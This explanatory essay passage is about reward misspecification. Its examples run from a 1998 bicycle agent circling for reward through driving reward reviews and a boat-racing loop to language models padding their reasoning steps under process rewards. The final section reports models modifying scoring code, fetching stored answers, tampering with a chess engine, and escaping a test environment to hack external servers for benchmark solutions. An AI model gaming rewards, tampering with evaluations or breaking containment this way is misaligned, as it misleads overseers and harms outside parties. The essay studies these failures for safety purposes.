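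Mistakenly placing the goal at the centre of the circle makes the explanation fail, because a bicycle on that path never gets closer to the goal and would earn no reward for progress. The 1998 bicycle earned reward by circling because part of every lap headed towards a goal some way off. The mistaken version also suggests that the agent reached the goal but didn't finish, when it actually stayed near where it started.

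Still, the evidence for the bicycle is far better than for the story that gives Branwen's page its title. In that story, the army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to recognize cloudy weather instead, because the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days. Branwen collected versions going back to 1992, none of which leads back to a first-hand report. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the kind of tank, and whether the network picked up on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

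Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that Fredkin was right. Randløv and Alstrøm, however, published the size of the bicycle's circles and their own explanation, so readers can check later versions against the paper.

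### What people infer from it

Branwen would like people to stop telling the tank story and worry more about wrong reward functions. Branwen argues that a program learns to pursue only what it is rewarded for, and designers leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the bicycle to reach the goal, and presumably didn't think to specify that progress shouldn't count if the bicycle then rode back. Branwen points out that such a gap looks obvious once you have seen the result, but that common sense makes it hard to notice beforehand.

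Branwen concludes that improving the learning algorithm makes a wrong reward more harmful. A poor algorithm may do little with such a reward, but a good one will get more of whatever is rewarded. Collecting more data doesn't help either, though it would if the problem were an unrepresentative set of photographs.

The bicycle is good evidence that a sensible-looking reward can have a gap, since Randløv and Alstrøm knew the task well and still missed this one. It doesn't support the claim that better learners do more damage, because the bicycle agent was a weak learner, and with the discount factor it probably used, a stronger one might well have ridden to the goal.

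Collections of similar stories can't show how often reward functions go wrong, because they include only failures. Their sources also vary a lot in reliability. One entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* is based on a tweet about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

### Was it just a toy error?

A sceptic can reply that this was ordinary debugging. Randløv and Alstrøm saw the circles, worked out the cause and changed the reward, and their paper describes the episode in a few sentences. On this view, developers will find and fix any flaw that obvious in a reward before anyone relies on the system.

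One way to test this is to look at reward functions that researchers published as finished work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly used shaping, such as rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

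Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers more closely, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy. About two decades earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell had published a way to guarantee that it wouldn't.

The review then compared two cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Yet of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward. This can happen when the reward for the distance covered before the crash is larger than the penalty for crashing.

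The other two weren't strict either. A reward function can penalize crashes and still allow many of them. Suppose a car earns 10 for a full trip and 5 for half a trip, and loses 10 if it crashes. A crash at the halfway point then scores −5, which is worse than the 0 for staying parked. But one successful trip makes up for two such crashes, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than two trips in three.

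Knox and colleagues calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to average for each of nine published reward functions to score driving and staying parked equally. Even the strictest function would score driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would.

One of the nine reward functions behind these figures came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The calculations also don't discount rewards, as is usual for a task that has an end, but nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. The figures therefore show which outcomes the reward functions rank higher, but the trained cars may have behaved differently.

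The review partly supports the sceptic on loops. Knox and colleagues found no car that drove in circles to collect reward, and they suggest that trial and error had eliminated such blatant failures. All eight teams that described their reward design to them had kept adjusting the reward function until the car drove acceptably.

But trial and error removes only the mistakes that somebody notices. Knox and colleagues did find a milder loophole in the racing game, where the reward encouraged the car to stay in the middle of the track, so it took a worse line than it could have. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents used for tuning, which gives it time to find loopholes the earlier agents didn't. The mistake in the bicycle's reward was easy to fix because anyone could see the circles, but many mistakes in reward functions are harder to see.

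Outsiders would often struggle to spot them, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run. Similar omissions in the 1998 paper make it hard to say whether the bicycle's circles were optimal.

### A loop that beat finishing

Knox and colleagues suggest testing for loopholes by taking a run that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and checking which version earns more reward. A similar comparison exists for a boat-racing program.

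OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a game in which players are supposed to finish a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, circling earned more points than a boat could score by completing the course in the normal way.

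Potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped, because it preserves the best policies of the original reward, which here was the game's own score, and that score rewarded circling. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, so they had already added the game to an internal benchmark.

A partial reward can also hold an agent back without any loop. Branwen quotes a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who trained a simulated robot arm to stack bricks and rewarded it for grasping one. In one of their failed designs, the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward.

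### Language models that pad their reasoning

Language models are a closer parallel to the bicycle. Developers can train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers, but this gives the model little information about which part of a solution went wrong. Some developers therefore add process rewards, a form of shaping in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning for correctness.

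Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with both kinds of reward. They added 5 for a correct answer to a score of up to 1 for each step. The model learned to write large numbers of short, empty steps. In one example, it was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. Its first step was "Understand pattern", which earned 0.98 even though it contained no information about the sequence. Later steps were a single word or emoji, and even "nothing" earned 0.13. The solution earned 146.42 in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

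At 0.12 a step, 42 useless steps earn more reward than a correct answer. The stated objective also had no discounting, so the hundredth step counted as much as the first. The usual explanation of the bicycle, that endless laps add up to more reward than arriving, therefore fits this model better than it fits the bicycle.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every step. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions, or repeating a step from the middle, and comparing the total rewards. Even with the subtraction, the padded versions could score higher than the originals. The amount would have to exceed 0.98 for adding "Understand pattern" to lower the total, and nearly every useful step would then lower it too.

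Two other changes worked. The first, which Gao and colleagues call Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step receives its full score and the last receives nothing. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. Adding a hundred more steps leaves the total at 0.9. The scores between the first and last cancel, much as potentials do in Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, although the model can still influence the first score.

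The second change, Clip, sets a threshold for each step's score. A step that scores above the threshold gets zero reward, and a step that scores below it gets a penalty equal to the difference, so adding extra steps can never increase the total.

Gao and colleagues tested the trained models on MATH, a standard set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90 |
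| Reward for correct answers only | 30.58 |
| With process rewards, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Process rewards cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Both changes reversed the loss, but they improved only slightly on rewarding correct answers alone, by 0.1 percentage points for Delta and 0.86 for the combination.

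The experiment also provides some evidence on capability. When Gao and colleagues rescaled the process rewards by a standard method, the model's accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after two passes through the data to 12.36 per cent after five. Branwen's argument would predict this decline with longer training on the same reward. But the comparison involved only one small model, so it doesn't show that larger models exploit a faulty reward more. Capability might matter partly because training depends on what the original model is already likely to try, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A model that tries more kinds of solution could also find more ways to collect unearned reward.

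Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without getting more answers right. The very short solutions may have a similar cause, since a model that loses reward for bad steps can avoid the loss by writing fewer steps. These cases weaken the toy-error objection, because experienced researchers made much the same mistake 25 years after the bicycle. But Gao and colleagues found the problem quickly, partly because they separately measured the share of correct answers. Without such a measure, padded reasoning could be mistaken for careful work.

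### Models that reason about the test

Some recent models have tried to tamper with a test or get hold of its answers, which the bicycle agent could not have done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models working on software and AI research tasks had modified the code that tested or scored their work. Some looked for a stored reference answer and returned it instead of solving the problem. In a Palisade Research study the same year, models had to win at chess against a stronger opponent, and some tried to delete or alter the opponent's chess program. In July 2026, two OpenAI models running without guardrails for a test broke out of their closed environment and hacked into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark task.

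These models used information about how someone would judge their work. The bicycle agent had only its readings of the bicycle and the goal, and its table of estimates. Nothing suggests that it represented Randløv and Alstrøm's wishes, so it could not have recognised that circling went against them. The padding in Gao and colleagues' experiment could also have arisen without any knowledge of how the text would be judged, since training reinforces whatever text scores well. But a language model may know a good deal about graders, so the experiment can't rule out that this knowledge played a part.

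Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because, in their view, an agent is unfairly blamed for correctly optimizing a flawed reward. The objection is fair in the bicycle's case, where Randløv and Alstrøm fixed the problem by changing the reward. It is less convincing when a model rewrites the code that scores it. Developers then have to protect the scoring code as well as choose a better reward, and the bicycle experiment doesn't show how to protect the code.
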